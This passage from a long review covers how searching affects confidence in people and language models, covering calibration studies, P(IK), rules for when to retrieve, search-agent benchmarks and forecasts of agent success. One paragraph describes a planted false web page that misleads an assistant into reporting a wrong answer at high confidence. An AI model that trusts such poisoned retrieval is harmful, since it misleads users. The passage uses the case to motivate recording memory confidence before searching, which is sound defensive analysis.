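In the same study, Lew and Flanagin had some participants look up the answers they had missed, gave others the answers directly and told the rest nothing. Self-ratings and predicted scores did not differ between these groups. An earlier study in the same paper, with 249 people, also found no overall effect of searching on self-ratings.

These results count against any claim that searching always inflates people's view of themselves. But they are less of a problem for Ward than they might seem, because in both studies everyone first tried to answer from memory and had to say which questions they could not answer. A similar step reduced confidence in Ward's fifth experiment and in Flanagin and Lew's earlier work, so it may have prevented the effect here too.

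In a conference poster, *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, Bittner and Storm (2021) confirmed that people who search for one thing become more likely to search for the next. They did not find conclusive evidence that searching changes how people judge their own knowledge, but this does not show that the effect is absent.

Related research on memory has a mixed record. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) started much of it with experiments on how people remember information they expect to find on a computer. In one experiment, hard trivia questions appeared to bring computers to mind. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated that experiment in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science between 2010 and 2015* and did not find the effect. Gong and Yang (2024) pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles in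 *Google effects on memory* and found a moderate average effect. But individual results ranged from d = −0.85 to d = 4.38, and the outcomes included memory tests, brain measurements and self-esteem, so we can learn little about self-assessment from the average. The review also left out unpublished studies, which are more likely to have null results.

Much of the evidence comes from asking people whether they agree with statements such as "I am smart" or "I am proud of my memory". Someone can feel cleverer after a successful quiz without assigning a higher probability to any answer. The predicted scores and the test of where answers came from are better evidence, but most of this better evidence comes from one series of experiments.

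Internet access can also make people more modest about what they know. Ferguson, McLean and Risko (2015) asked about 100 people general-knowledge questions, with and without access to the web. Participants said whether they thought they knew each answer (Risko, *Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions*), and those who said "don't know" while they had access then had to look it up (TheJournal.ie, 2016). People were about 5% more likely to say they didn't know when they had access, and in some contexts they also reported a weaker feeling of knowing.

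This need not contradict Fisher or Ward, because these people gave their reports before searching. Their confidence in their memory may not have fallen, either. Saying "don't know" led them to the right answer, and *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know things* suggests that they may have wanted to check an answer or satisfy their curiosity. Someone who is 80% sure of a capital city might reasonably say "I know it" when the alternative is silence, but "I don't know" when they can quickly look it up. Their confidence would be the same in both cases, and only their standard for claiming knowledge would differ. A numerical probability would distinguish a change of standard from a change of belief, which a yes-or-no report can't do.

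Most of these experiments used a conventional search engine. People who ask a conversational assistant may react differently, since the reply plainly comes from something other than themselves. *Mind or Machine?* reports two experiments in which, unlike a search engine, a digital agent did not raise people's ratings of their own abilities when they used it to look up information. A more humanlike agent may even have lowered them, compared with a less humanlike agent or with thinking alone. The researchers posted their data in November 2023, so the findings may not hold for people who now draft and revise their work with a chatbot, which makes it much harder to say whose idea a sentence was.

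### Confidence in the answer that a search returns

The club secretary's other question was whether B really is the chair. Lau and Coiera (2008) studied this kind of judgement in *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making* by asking students health questions, such as whether vitamin C supplements help prevent colds or whether a mosquito bite can transmit AIDS. The students answered each question, searched three reputable health sources and answered again, rating their confidence both times on a four-point scale. On average they spent about six minutes and opened three documents per question. The analysis covers 928 responses from 211 people. In the table, "confident" includes "very confident".

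| | Before searching | After searching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | 568 | 761 |
| Right answers held confidently | 350 (61.6%) | 727 (95.5%) |
| Wrong answers | 360 | 167 |
| Wrong answers held confidently | 199 (55.3%) | 137 (82.0%) |
| Share of confident answers that were right | 64% | 84% |

Searching raised accuracy from 61% to 82%. It also raised the share of wrong answers that people held confidently from 55.3% to 82.0%, but there were so many fewer wrong answers that the number held confidently fell from 199 to 137. A confident answer was also more likely to be right after a search than before one.

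A perfectly calibrated searcher would show the same pattern. In the chess federation example, the assistant gives its wrong answers 60% confidence before it searches. After searching, it has only 120 wrong answers in 1,000, but it is 93% or 97% confident in 40 of them because it read a page that named the wrong person. The share of its wrong answers given above 90% confidence therefore rises from zero to a third, even though every confidence level it states is correct for the evidence it has. This happens because good evidence is sometimes misleading, so many of the remaining errors will have a convincing source.

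Part of the increase may also come from how Lau and Coiera counted. They included 147 "don't know" replies in the 360 wrong answers given before searching, but removed "don't know" replies given after searching. The right-hand column therefore leaves out people who still said they didn't know.

The study still gives some reason for concern. People expressed low confidence in 43% of their wrong answers before searching, but only 18% afterwards. A listener who checked only the low-confidence answers would have missed most of the errors. Calculated from the table's two levels of confidence, the AUROC is about 0.53 before searching and 0.57 after, so confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones either time. When people said they didn't know the answer before searching and then gave a wrong one afterwards, they were confident in 15 of 27 cases.

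High confidence also made people less likely to reconsider. After searching, the students saw a summary of earlier participants' answers. People with low confidence changed 34% of their answers, compared with 6% for people with high confidence. Most changes were from a wrong answer to a right one, so the confident people who were wrong missed a useful correction.

"Confident" has no exact meaning, so we can't say whether an 84% success rate is too low for it. *Distributed metacognition* (Dunn, Risko, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) compared people's judgements more directly with their performance. It found more bias for answers people retrieved from the Internet than for answers from memory, and lower metacognitive sensitivity, the psychologists' term for resolution. As with a model's figures, a listener can correct for bias far more easily than for poor resolution.

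*An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* (Mattes and Pieschl, 2022) found a much smaller problem. In the study, 166 people wrote explanations, such as why Swiss cheese has holes, and had 15 minutes for each. They rated their confidence on a 7-point scale before and after writing. When they had the Internet, the first rating was a form of look-up confidence and the second was a form of answer confidence. Two trained raters then scored the explanations without knowing which ones people had written with the Internet.

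Before writing their explanations, people overrated them by 0.60 points with the Internet and 0.25 without it. After writing, they overrated them by 0.55 and 0.25 points. These differences between the groups are small (d = 0.19 and 0.16), and the reported p-values of 0.031 and 0.035 come from one-sided tests. Both would be above the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-sided test.

Mattes and Pieschl then showed participants the scoring scheme before they wrote and rated two further explanations. Ratings became more accurate, and when participants used the Internet, their ratings closely matched the scores. So some of the apparent overconfidence came from disagreement about what makes a good explanation. People who thought two clear sentences were enough had judged their work correctly by their own standard. Factual questions leave less room for such disagreement, which may be one reason Dunn and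 colleagues found a clearer effect.

The research doesn't settle whether people are more overconfident before a search or after it. Mattes and Pieschl note that Pieschl (2021) found greater overestimation before searching, in a task that involved writing explanations. Dunn and colleagues used factual questions and found that the Internet increased overconfidence more in judgements made after searching.

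### Doubting a good source because of a poor memory

The two judgements can also interfere in the opposite direction. Levy discusses experiments by Fernbach and colleagues, who asked people for their views on government policies and then asked them to explain step by step how the policies would work. People discovered they understood the policies less well than they had thought, and their views became less extreme. Other researchers have replicated this result several times, though Crawford and Ruscio replicated only the fall in self-rated understanding.

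The experimenters welcomed the shift as a sign of intellectual humility, but Levy argues that it was often a mistake. Few people can explain how a vaccine works or how a carbon tax would affect an economy. Their views on such things rest, often quite reasonably, on what experts say rather than on their own understanding. People who find out that they can't explain the mechanism should change their view of why their belief is justified, but they shouldn't become much less confident in it.

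Levy's argument depends on the experts being reliable, and he accepts that in some fields they aren't. Where a source is reliable, the same reasoning applies to simple facts. The club secretary may realise that they could never have named the chair unaided. That is a good reason for them to trust their memory less, but it doesn't make the federation's page less trustworthy.

### What carries over to a language model

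A search doesn't change a language model's weights, so a tester can undo its effect by deleting the retrieved pages from the model's input. The tester can ask the model how likely it is to answer correctly without tools, once before searching and once with the pages in view, and compare both estimates with its accuracy without any pages. A tester can't make a person forget what they have just read, so Fisher had to ask about unrelated topics and Ward had to set a second quiz.

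A model may be right to change the figure for a single question. If a page shows that B took over after the training cutoff, the model has good reason to doubt the name it recalled. But over many questions these changes should cancel out, for the reason given earlier about average credences. A model that consistently raised its estimate of its own recall after reading would be making the same mistake as Ward's participants.

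Some of the proposed causes have no obvious equivalent in a model. People may misread a fast search as a sign of their own knowledge, but the text a model receives is normally the same whether the search took one second or 25. The sources usually stay in the model's context while it writes, often with their addresses, whereas a person who read a page an hour ago may remember only the fact. A model can still misreport where a claim came from, but a developer can check the claim against the stored text.

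Hindsight seems more likely to be a problem for both people and models. Like the secretary, a model with B's name in its input already has the answer when it estimates whether it could have recalled it. A developer can easily copy the step that helped people by making the model write down an answer and a probability from memory, and storing both, before allowing it to search.

That precaution protects the model's estimate of what it remembers, but it doesn't stop the model from trusting a page too much. A model can accurately record that it doesn't know something and then believe an out-of-date list. The human studies suggest what to test in models, such as whether low-confidence answers are still more likely to be wrong after a search. They can't be used to estimate the size of the error in any particular model, because the students' confidence came from reading, habit and self-image, while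 a model's stated confidence comes from its training and its input.

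## Confidence in memory, and the decision to search

An assistant that sometimes answers from memory has to judge, before searching, how likely its recalled answer is to be right, because the more likely it is, the less a search could add. An assistant that searches before every answer has little use for this estimate.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to make this estimate, which they called P(IK), the probability that "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question from a model and marked each one right or wrong. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then gave the model an extra output and trained it to predict the label from the question. On trivia questions held back from training, the largest model,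 with 52 billion parameters, produced well-calibrated P(IK) estimates with an AUROC of 0.86.

P(IK) differs slightly from memory confidence: it is the chance that a randomly drawn answer is right, while memory confidence is the chance that the model's most likely answer is right. Suppose a model names A as chair of the chess federation in 60% of its answers and B in 40%, and these shares match the real probabilities. Its memory confidence should then be 60%, but its P(IK) should be only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%.

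One of the test questions asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and P(IK) was 18%. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in front of the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. The model had no further training, so its weights held no more about rodeo than before. P(IK) had changed from a forecast of recall to a forecast of whether the model would answer correctly with that article in view, which is close to answer confidence. The two numbers alone don't show this change. P(IK) also rose on average across the trivia questions when articles were added, and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

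So P(IK) measures memory only if the developer reads it before any documents arrive. A later reading can still help the agent decide whether to search again.

The score had weaknesses even as a measure of memory. A model trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic problems well (AUROC 0.93), but its confidence scores were poorly calibrated (Brier score 0.19, compared with 0.04 when the training also covered arithmetic). On unfamiliar tasks its confidence was mostly too low, which would make an agent search more than it needed to.

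Kadavath and colleagues also compared two models trained on different text, to test whether P(IK) reflected what a particular model knew or just how hard the question was. Each model's P(IK) averaged 0.46 to 0.48 on questions that only it got right, and 0.41 on questions that only the other got right. The difference is real but small, so much of the score seems to reflect general difficulty. This matters for deciding whether to search, because a fact that is hard to remember may also be hard to find.

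### When a search is worth its cost

Let m be memory confidence and L be look-up confidence. Let v be how much more a right answer is worth to the user than a wrong one, and c the cost of searching, including fees, delay and any loss of privacy from sending out the query. Relative to a wrong answer, answering from memory is worth mv on average, and searching first is worth Lv − c. The assistant should therefore search when

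(L − m) × v > c.

In the federation example, m is 0.60 and L is 0.88. If the right name is worth $1 to the user and a search costs 5 cents, searching raises the answer's expected value by 28 cents, so it is clearly worthwhile.

The rule also shows how sure the assistant must be to skip the search. L depends partly on m, because a failed search leaves the assistant with only its memory. In the example, L = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2m, so the gain from searching is 0.76 − 0.8m, which is more than 0.05 when m is below about 0.89. At 20 cents a search, the threshold falls to 0.70. If searching is free, it is 0.95, the reliability of the page. When m is above 0.95, a page naming someone else shouldn't change the assistant's answer.

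Low memory confidence is therefore not a sufficient reason to search. If nobody has published the chair's name, L is no higher than m and the search is wasted, however little the assistant remembers. An agent that compares m with one fixed threshold in effect assumes that searches work about equally well for every question. Whether models can predict that a particular search will succeed is a separate question.

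The rule also assumes that the user will act on whatever answer comes back. If the user can decline to act, the comparison is between the best choice available before the search and the best choice after it. In the example of the club with the trophy, that made the search worth about 0.15, which can't be calculated from L − m alone.

### Tests of when to retrieve

In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Marina and colleagues compared 35 methods for deciding when to retrieve. Eight were recently published systems, and the other 27 were standard uncertainty scores, such as the model's uncertainty over each token or the agreement among several sampled answers. All used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a keyword search of Wikipedia. The test covered 500 questions from each of six datasets, three of which have questions that need facts from more than one place.

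The first four columns of figures below give the percentage of questions answered correctly. "Best score" is whichever uncertainty score did best on that dataset, which slightly overstates its performance. "Hindsight" is an idealized system that evidently retrieves exactly when the answer from memory would be wrong, since its reported number of retrievals matches the number of wrong answers from memory. The last two columns, calculated on that basis, give the percentage of questions where retrieval turned a wrong answer into a right one and the percentage where it did the reverse.

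| Dataset | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Best score | Hindsight | Corrected | Spoiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 60.8 | 16.2 | 11.2 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.8 | 36.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 66.2 | 73.6 | 10.0 | 12.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 38.4 | 50.0 | 18.2 | 12.6 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 46.0 | 17.4 | 5.0 |
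| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 16.4 | 5.8 | 6.4 |

The best evidence for using memory confidence to decide when to search comes from TriviaQA. Always retrieving did worse than never retrieving, because it corrected 50 of the 500 answers but made 63 correct ones wrong. Using the best uncertainty score to decide when to retrieve beat both policies, with retrieval on only 28% of questions. Given Good's theorem, this model must have been using some of the passages badly. A stronger model with a better search engine would probably make fewer correct answers wrong, but the risk is unlikely to disappear.

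On four of the other datasets, the best score led the model to retrieve for at least 96% of questions, so it saved almost no retrievals. Accuracy was within about a percentage point of always retrieving. A model whose memory is poor for nearly every question can skip few retrievals without losing accuracy.

Some of the gap between the best score and hindsight is surely room for improvement, but no estimate of memory could close it entirely, because a model that is rightly 60% sure of each of ten answers can't identify which four are wrong.

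A system can also answer well without a useful estimate of what it remembers. DRAGIN, one of the published systems, had the highest accuracy on TriviaQA, at 66.6%. Yet the signal it used to trigger retrieval was barely better than chance at separating questions the model could answer from memory from those it couldn't, with an AUROC of 0.52. DRAGIN retrieved about twice per question and called the language model about four times, while the best uncertainty score came within 0.4 percentage points of its accuracy with 1.3 model calls. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, though, repeated retrieval was worth the extra computation, as DRAGIN was right 45.6% of the time, against 38.4% for the best uncertainty score. Questions that need several facts may need several decisions about whether to search, and a single estimate for the whole question is a crude guide to those decisions.

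### Unnecessary and missing searches

In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide an agent's work into steps, each with its own small question, and look at each decision to search separately. The agent over-searches in a step when it searches for an answer it could have got from its weights and the earlier steps. It under-searches when it doesn't search and gets that step's answer wrong.

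Researchers tested two search agents, R1-Searcher and Search-R1, built on the same 7-billion-parameter model. For each step that used a search, they had the model answer again without searching and checked whether the answer was equivalent. R1-Searcher could have skipped 20.2% of its searches and Search-R1 27.7%. A larger model checked the answers from steps without a search, and found that R1-Searcher was wrong in 63% of those steps and Search-R1 in 34%.

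These figures can count sensible decisions as errors. Suppose an agent is rightly 60% sure that A is the chair, and searches, as the rule recommends. Its memory would have been right in 60% of such cases, so 60% of those sensible searches would count as over-search. Under-search has a similar problem because it includes any error in a step without a search, even a slip in reasoning or a gap that no available page could fill. The measures seem more useful for comparing agents on the same questions than for judging how well any one of them decides.

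Wu and colleagues used confidence to improve decisions about when to search through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and receives a reward for each. To earn their reward, the model had to answer correctly and, if it searched, assign a probability above 0.4 to every token in its queries. In a smaller agent, under-search fell from 42% to 35% of non-search steps, while over-search fell only from 21% to 20%. Average accuracy across seven datasets rose from 30.9% to 34.4%. But confidence in a query's wording is different from confidence in memory, since a model can be sure how to ask who chairs a federation without knowing who does.

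Some agents never make the decision at all. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ADASEARCH*, scored agents on how well their choices to answer from memory matched the questions they could in fact answer from memory. Search-R1 scored zero. It searched on every question, although it could have answered 27.6% of them unaided. (The closeness to Wu's 27.7% is a coincidence, since one figure counts questions and the other counts steps.)

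A score of zero means that the agent's behaviour shows no awareness of what it knows, though the model may still have information about what it knows. Search-R1's training rewarded right answers and didn't penalise searches. Without a search penalty (c = 0), the rule is to search whenever look-up confidence is higher than memory confidence, so this training gives an agent little incentive to estimate how much higher it is.

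When Lin, Chen and colleagues tried to reduce searching by taking 0.05 off the reward for a right answer for each search, the agents skipped many searches they needed. Their method, *AdaSearch*, trains the decision to search separately. The model first learns to answer questions both with and without search. The researchers then sample its answers from memory, label a question "yes" if at least half are right, and train the model to reason about whether it knows the answer before choosing "yes" or "no".

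With a small Qwen model, this raised the awareness score from 0.1 to 54.0 out of 100, while accuracy fell from 38.1% to 36.0%. Results were similar with a small Llama model. The agents made 34% to 38% fewer searches. Whether that reduction justifies the lower accuracy depends on the resources each search uses, which the awareness score doesn't measure.

The 50% threshold is hard to justify in general. In the federation example, an assistant with a memory confidence of 0.50 would be 36 percentage points less accurate if it didn't search. Skipping the search makes sense only if avoiding it is worth more than a third as much as a right answer. Raising the threshold above 50% in *AdaSearch* increased accuracy, as expected from the rule, but lowered the awareness score.

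Making the decision explicit also makes errors easier to diagnose, which Lin, Chen and colleagues think matters most in fields such as medicine and finance. If an agent skips a search and gets the answer wrong, its written reasoning can help a user see whether the agent overrated its memory or misread the question. A stated confidence in memory would help in much the same way, and would also let a user who disagreed with the decision ask for a search.

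### How often leading models guess

The agents in these experiments were small. A benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives some evidence about memory in the leading models of late 2026. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models get no documents or tools. They are told to answer only if they are confident, since it is better to abstain than to be wrong.

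Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines its main measure of guessing, the "hallucination rate", as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. This is roughly how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know, rather than the share of its answers that are wrong.

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 17, 2026) gives the rate as 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave it as 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore guesses more than GPT-6 Astra, the model it replaced.

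Argon got 48% of the questions right, against 58% for Carbon, either because it cautiously withholds some answers that would have been right or because it has less knowledge. Opus 5.5 has more knowledge than either. The benchmark's net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, and Opus 5.5's net score of 48 implies that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. When Opus 5.5 answered, it was right about 79% of the time, compared with about 96% for Argon (leaving out partly correct answers).

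Suppose each model searched whenever it would have abstained on this test, and otherwise answered from memory. Out of 100 questions, Argon would answer about 50 from memory and get 2 wrong. Opus 5.5 would answer about 83 from memory and get 17 wrong. Argon would need many more searches, but a search usually does little harm compared with a wrong answer about law or health. Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest that models that know little but rarely guess may suit work with tools, because they can pass on the questions they can't answer.

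The benchmark can't show whether models would behave like this. A model that guesses when its only other option is not to answer might search if it could, much as people were slightly more willing to say "don't know" when they had access to the web. Separate tests are also needed to measure how its stated confidence changes when search is available.

A low rate isn't proof of good self-knowledge either. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and in an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. A high rate could come from a low threshold for answering rather than poor self-knowledge. The net score counts a right answer as +1 and a wrong one as −1, so answering raises the expected score whenever a model is more than 50% sure. A calibrated model that answered on that basis would make many wrong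 guesses without misjudging its memory. Asking for a probability with each answer would separate the two explanations.

### What memory is worth after a search

So far, the case for memory confidence concerns the agent's decision to search. A user who gets an answer after a search may see no reason to care what the model would have answered from memory. If the federation's own page names B, it hardly matters that the model's memory confidence in A was 60%. Answer confidence already accounts for both the page and the memory, and a second percentage might only confuse people.

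Still, searches can time out or return nothing relevant, leaving the assistant with only its memory. They can also return passages that lead the model away from a right answer, as happened with 63 of the TriviaQA questions. An assistant that had recorded its first answer, and how sure it was, would have some basis for resisting such passages. This is a good reason for the assistant to keep its confidence figure, but it doesn't show that the user needs to see it.

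Deliberately false pages are a better reason to show the memory figure. Suppose someone has planted a page that names B whoever the chair is. The page is no evidence, so A should stay at 60%. An assistant that took it for an ordinary page would report B at 93% and be right only 40% of the time. The planted page can't affect a memory figure recorded before the search, unless the same false claim had already reached the training data, but it can affect a confidence score taken afterwards. When Kadavath and colleagues gave a model worked solutions to maths problems, P(IK) was lower when the solutions ended in wrong answers than when they were correct, but the wrong solutions still partly fooled the model.

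Agreement between memory and a page is also some evidence that the page is right, and the better the memory, the stronger that evidence. If the model starts with 60% confidence in A, a page naming A raises its confidence in A to 97%, and a page naming B raises its confidence in B to 93%, so agreement makes little difference. If it starts at 90%, a page naming A raises its confidence in A to more than 99%, while a page naming B raises its confidence in B to only 68%. The check is weaker if the page and the training text copied the same source. It is also a poor guide for facts that change, because when there is a new chair, a correct page should contradict the model's memory.

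The 68% already accounts for all this if the assistant calculated it correctly, so a user with no other information can use it as it is. But a user who knows that the federation held an election last month should give the model's memory much less weight, and one who suspects that the page is fake should go back to A at 90%. Neither of these users can make that correction if the assistant says only "B, 68%".

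## Judging in advance whether a search will succeed

The rule for when to search depends on look-up confidence as well as memory confidence. A user who asks "Is A the chair?" wants to know whether a claim is true, while one who asks "Can you find out who the chair is?" wants a forecast of whether the assistant will find the answer. An assistant may have no idea who chairs a federation and still be nearly certain of finding out, because federations usually list their officers online. It may also be fairly sure of a fact but doubt that any page mentions it.

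### How people judge what they can find

People seem to judge whether a search will succeed separately from judging their own memory. Risko, Ferguson and McLean (2016), in *On retrieving information from external knowledge stores*, studied this feeling of findability by asking people whether they knew the answer to each of a set of general-knowledge questions and how quickly they could find it online. *Metacognitive phenomena during human–Internet interactions* (Sidiropoulou and Metallidou, 2023) reviews the results, which show that searches tended to take less time when people expected to find the answer quickly.

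In a second study, participants also rated how likely they were to recognise the answer, a standard measure of the feeling of knowing. This rating was strongly related to whether people said they knew the answer, but the feeling of findability had no significant correlation with either. In a third study, the feeling of findability was associated with how hard it was to think of a query and how often people thought others searched for the same thing, both of which someone can judge without knowing anything about the answer.

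So people can report how findable an answer is without simply repeating how strongly they feel they know it, and a tester can ask for both. The two judgements aren't completely separate, though, since people with a stronger feeling of knowing also searched faster, perhaps because they could recognise the right answer on a page. The findability ratings were also about speed rather than correctness, and a quick search can return an outdated answer, such as the name of a chair who left last year.

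In *Ordinary Search Engine Users assessing Difficulty, Effort, and Outcome* (Singer, Norbisrath and Lewandowski, 2012), 56 adults in Hamburg answered yes or no, before each of 12 search tasks, to whether they would find the correct information. Simple tasks needed a single fact, such as when penicillin was discovered and by whom, while others needed several sources, such as a report on living conditions in Kazakhstan. People's judgements were more reliable for the simple tasks. Every task had a correct answer somewhere on public websites, so the study didn't test whether people notice when the web has no answer.

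After a search, the two judgements can become confused again, as they did for the fast searchers in Stone and Storm's *Search fluency as a misleading measure of memory* (2021).

### Four steps to a right answer

A search gives the assistant the right name only if somebody has published it, the assistant's query reaches the page, the assistant reads the page correctly, and the page is right. If each step has a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the search has about a 66% chance of giving the right name.

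| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far | What might help if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone has published the answer | 0.90 | 0.90 | Phoning the federation |
| The query reaches the page | 0.90 | 0.81 | Another query or search engine |
| The assistant reads the page correctly | 0.90 | 0.73 | Checking the passage again |
| The page is right | 0.90 | 0.66 | An independent source |

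Four good chances make a middling one. At 80% each, the product would be only 0.41.

The product slightly understates look-up confidence, because an assistant that finds no page can still answer from memory. Here, it finds no page 19% of the time. If its memory is right in 60% of those cases, that adds 0.11 and brings look-up confidence to about 0.77. The earlier federation example combined these steps into two parts. Its 80% chance of finding a page covered the first two steps, and its 95% reliability covered the last two.

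Agents can find the documents they need and still fail to read the answer from them. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports that every agent retrieved a larger share of the needed documents than the share of questions it got right, by 4.6 to 14.0 percentage points. One agent also ended 38% of its attempts without any answer, mostly because the retrieved text exceeded its input limit. A forecast for a long search should therefore include finishing as a fifth step.

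### Why the simple product can mislead

Multiplying is exact if each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, as in the table. It goes wrong if the assistant multiplies the overall success rate of each step instead. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin. If two steps both succeed when the coin lands heads, each has a 50% chance, and the product is 1/4. But they succeed together half the time. If the second step succeeds on tails instead, the product is still 1/4, yet the two never succeed together. For any two steps,

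P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + Cov(Y₁, Y₂),

where Y₁ and Y₂ are 1 for success and 0 for failure. The covariance is +1/4 for the first coin example and −1/4 for the second.

Obscure subjects tend to have few pages, and those pages may be hard to find and badly maintained, so several steps of a search can become less reliable at once. Suppose a search has four steps, and each step always works for half of an assistant's questions and works 80% of the time for the other half. Each step then succeeds 90% of the time overall, and multiplying the four rates gives a 66% chance of completing the search, but the assistant actually completes it 70% of the time. More importantly, 66% is wrong for every question. It is too low for the easy half, where the right figure is 100%, and too high for the rest, where it is 41%.

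Dependence lowers the chance of success when the easiest pages to find are the least accurate. Other sites have had years to link to an old page about the federation, so a search engine may rank it above the current one. If 90% of all pages on the subject are right but only 70% of those the search returns are right, the table's last figure drops from 0.66 to 0.51.

Repeated searches are dependent too, because a failed search is evidence that there is nothing to find. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works this out for an agent looking through a company's records for the specification of a product. Let p be the probability that the records contain the answer, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

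q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

The earlier federation example assumed that a second query had an 80% chance of finding a page even if the first failed. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that a relevant page exists, and that each query has an 89% chance of finding it if it does. The first query still has an 80% chance of success. But if it fails, the second has only a 44% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 9% chance. Allowing a second query then raises look-up confidence from 0.88 to 0.91 rather than 0.94, and even unlimited queries can't raise it past about 0.92.

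This formula may itself be too optimistic, because it assumes that, when the answer exists, each search succeeds or fails independently of the others. An agent that has misunderstood the question may write five bad queries in a row. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of web browsing on Korean subjects, gave agents up to ten searches per question. GPT-5.5 averaged 7.1 searches when it got the answer right and 9.2 when it got it wrong, and most other models showed the same pattern. The extra searches didn't necessarily cause the errors, since agents have a reason to stop once they find the answer. But a long run of searches is still a reason for an agent to lower its look-up confidence instead of repeating its first forecast.

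### Forecasting the benefit of a search

*SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) is the closest test of look-up confidence in language models. Before answering each question, a model estimated the probability that it would be right without searching and the probability that it would be right with up to three searches. It then attempted the question four times without search and four times with it. Asked where the poet Leonard Nathan was born, the model was right once without search and all four times with it.

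The main test had 1,632 questions, most of which required facts from more than one place. On average, search raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, but the gain varied widely across questions, with a standard deviation of 21.4 points. Predicting the gain well could therefore avoid many searches.

The model's forecasts were poor, with a Brier score of 0.237, worse than the 0.215 from giving the same two average success rates for every question. A statistical correction fitted to 120 other questions improved the score to 0.180, so the forecasts contained some information. But nearly all of the improvement came from better estimates of how hard each question was, and knowing only the type of question gave almost the same score (0.184).

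A formula in the benchmark explains how forecasts can improve so much and still be of little use for deciding when to search. Let ℓ be the average of the two forecasts and f the difference between them, and let ℓ* and Δ be the true values. The expected Brier score, averaged over the two forecasts, is

(ℓ − ℓ*)² + ¼(f − Δ)² + V,

where V comes from chance variation in the answers, which no forecast can remove. In the federation example, the true chances are 0.60 without search and 0.88 with it. A model that forecast 0.74 for both would have the right average, and the error in the difference would add only ¼ × 0.28², or about 0.02, to its score. Yet it would imply that searching was useless.

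Ning and colleagues therefore scored the predicted benefit separately. The raw forecasts did much worse than assuming the same average benefit for every question. None of the corrected forecasts or other predictors fitted to the 120 questions explained even 2% of the variation in benefit. Fitting new predictors to 1,100 questions didn't clearly help.

The researchers also tried a rule that doesn't use stated probabilities. The model answered twice from memory and searched only if the two answers disagreed. This saved 3,451 tokens per question compared with always searching, but the two trial answers used 2,210, and accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points. Given how they weighed tokens against accuracy, always searching was better, because agreement between the two answers was too weak a sign that a search would add nothing.

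These results come mainly from one DeepSeek model, which made its forecasts without reasoning first. A model that reasoned through the four steps might do better. The researchers also screened the questions to make sure that Wikipedia pages supported the answers, so the test hardly covers the first step, whether anyone has published the answer. That step may be the easiest to judge from the question alone.

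Some agents already try to forecast the search results themselves. *Seer* (2026) has a model predict what a query will return, so that a small research agent can compare possible actions before taking one. In one example, the model predicted that a query about an advertisement for a 1919 film would return a particular blog post about hatpins, and gave the correct title and address. Forecasts like this could help with the first two steps, but one selected success doesn't show how often they are right.

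### Forecasts before and after coding

Researchers have tested advance forecasts more fully on programming. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extend P(IK), the trained estimate of whether a model knows an answer, to tasks with many actions. They define P(IS), "the probability that I succeed", as

P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | I),

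where I is the information available when the model makes the estimate. If I contains only the user's question, P(IS) for a search agent is look-up confidence. If I also contains the pages it found and the answer it wrote, P(IS) is answer confidence.

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, in which agents make substantial changes to real software. Before an agent started each task, a second copy of its model read the code, without running or changing it, and estimated the agent's chance of success. After the agent finished, another copy reviewed the change and gave its own estimate.

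| Model | Tasks completed correctly | Average forecast before | Average estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

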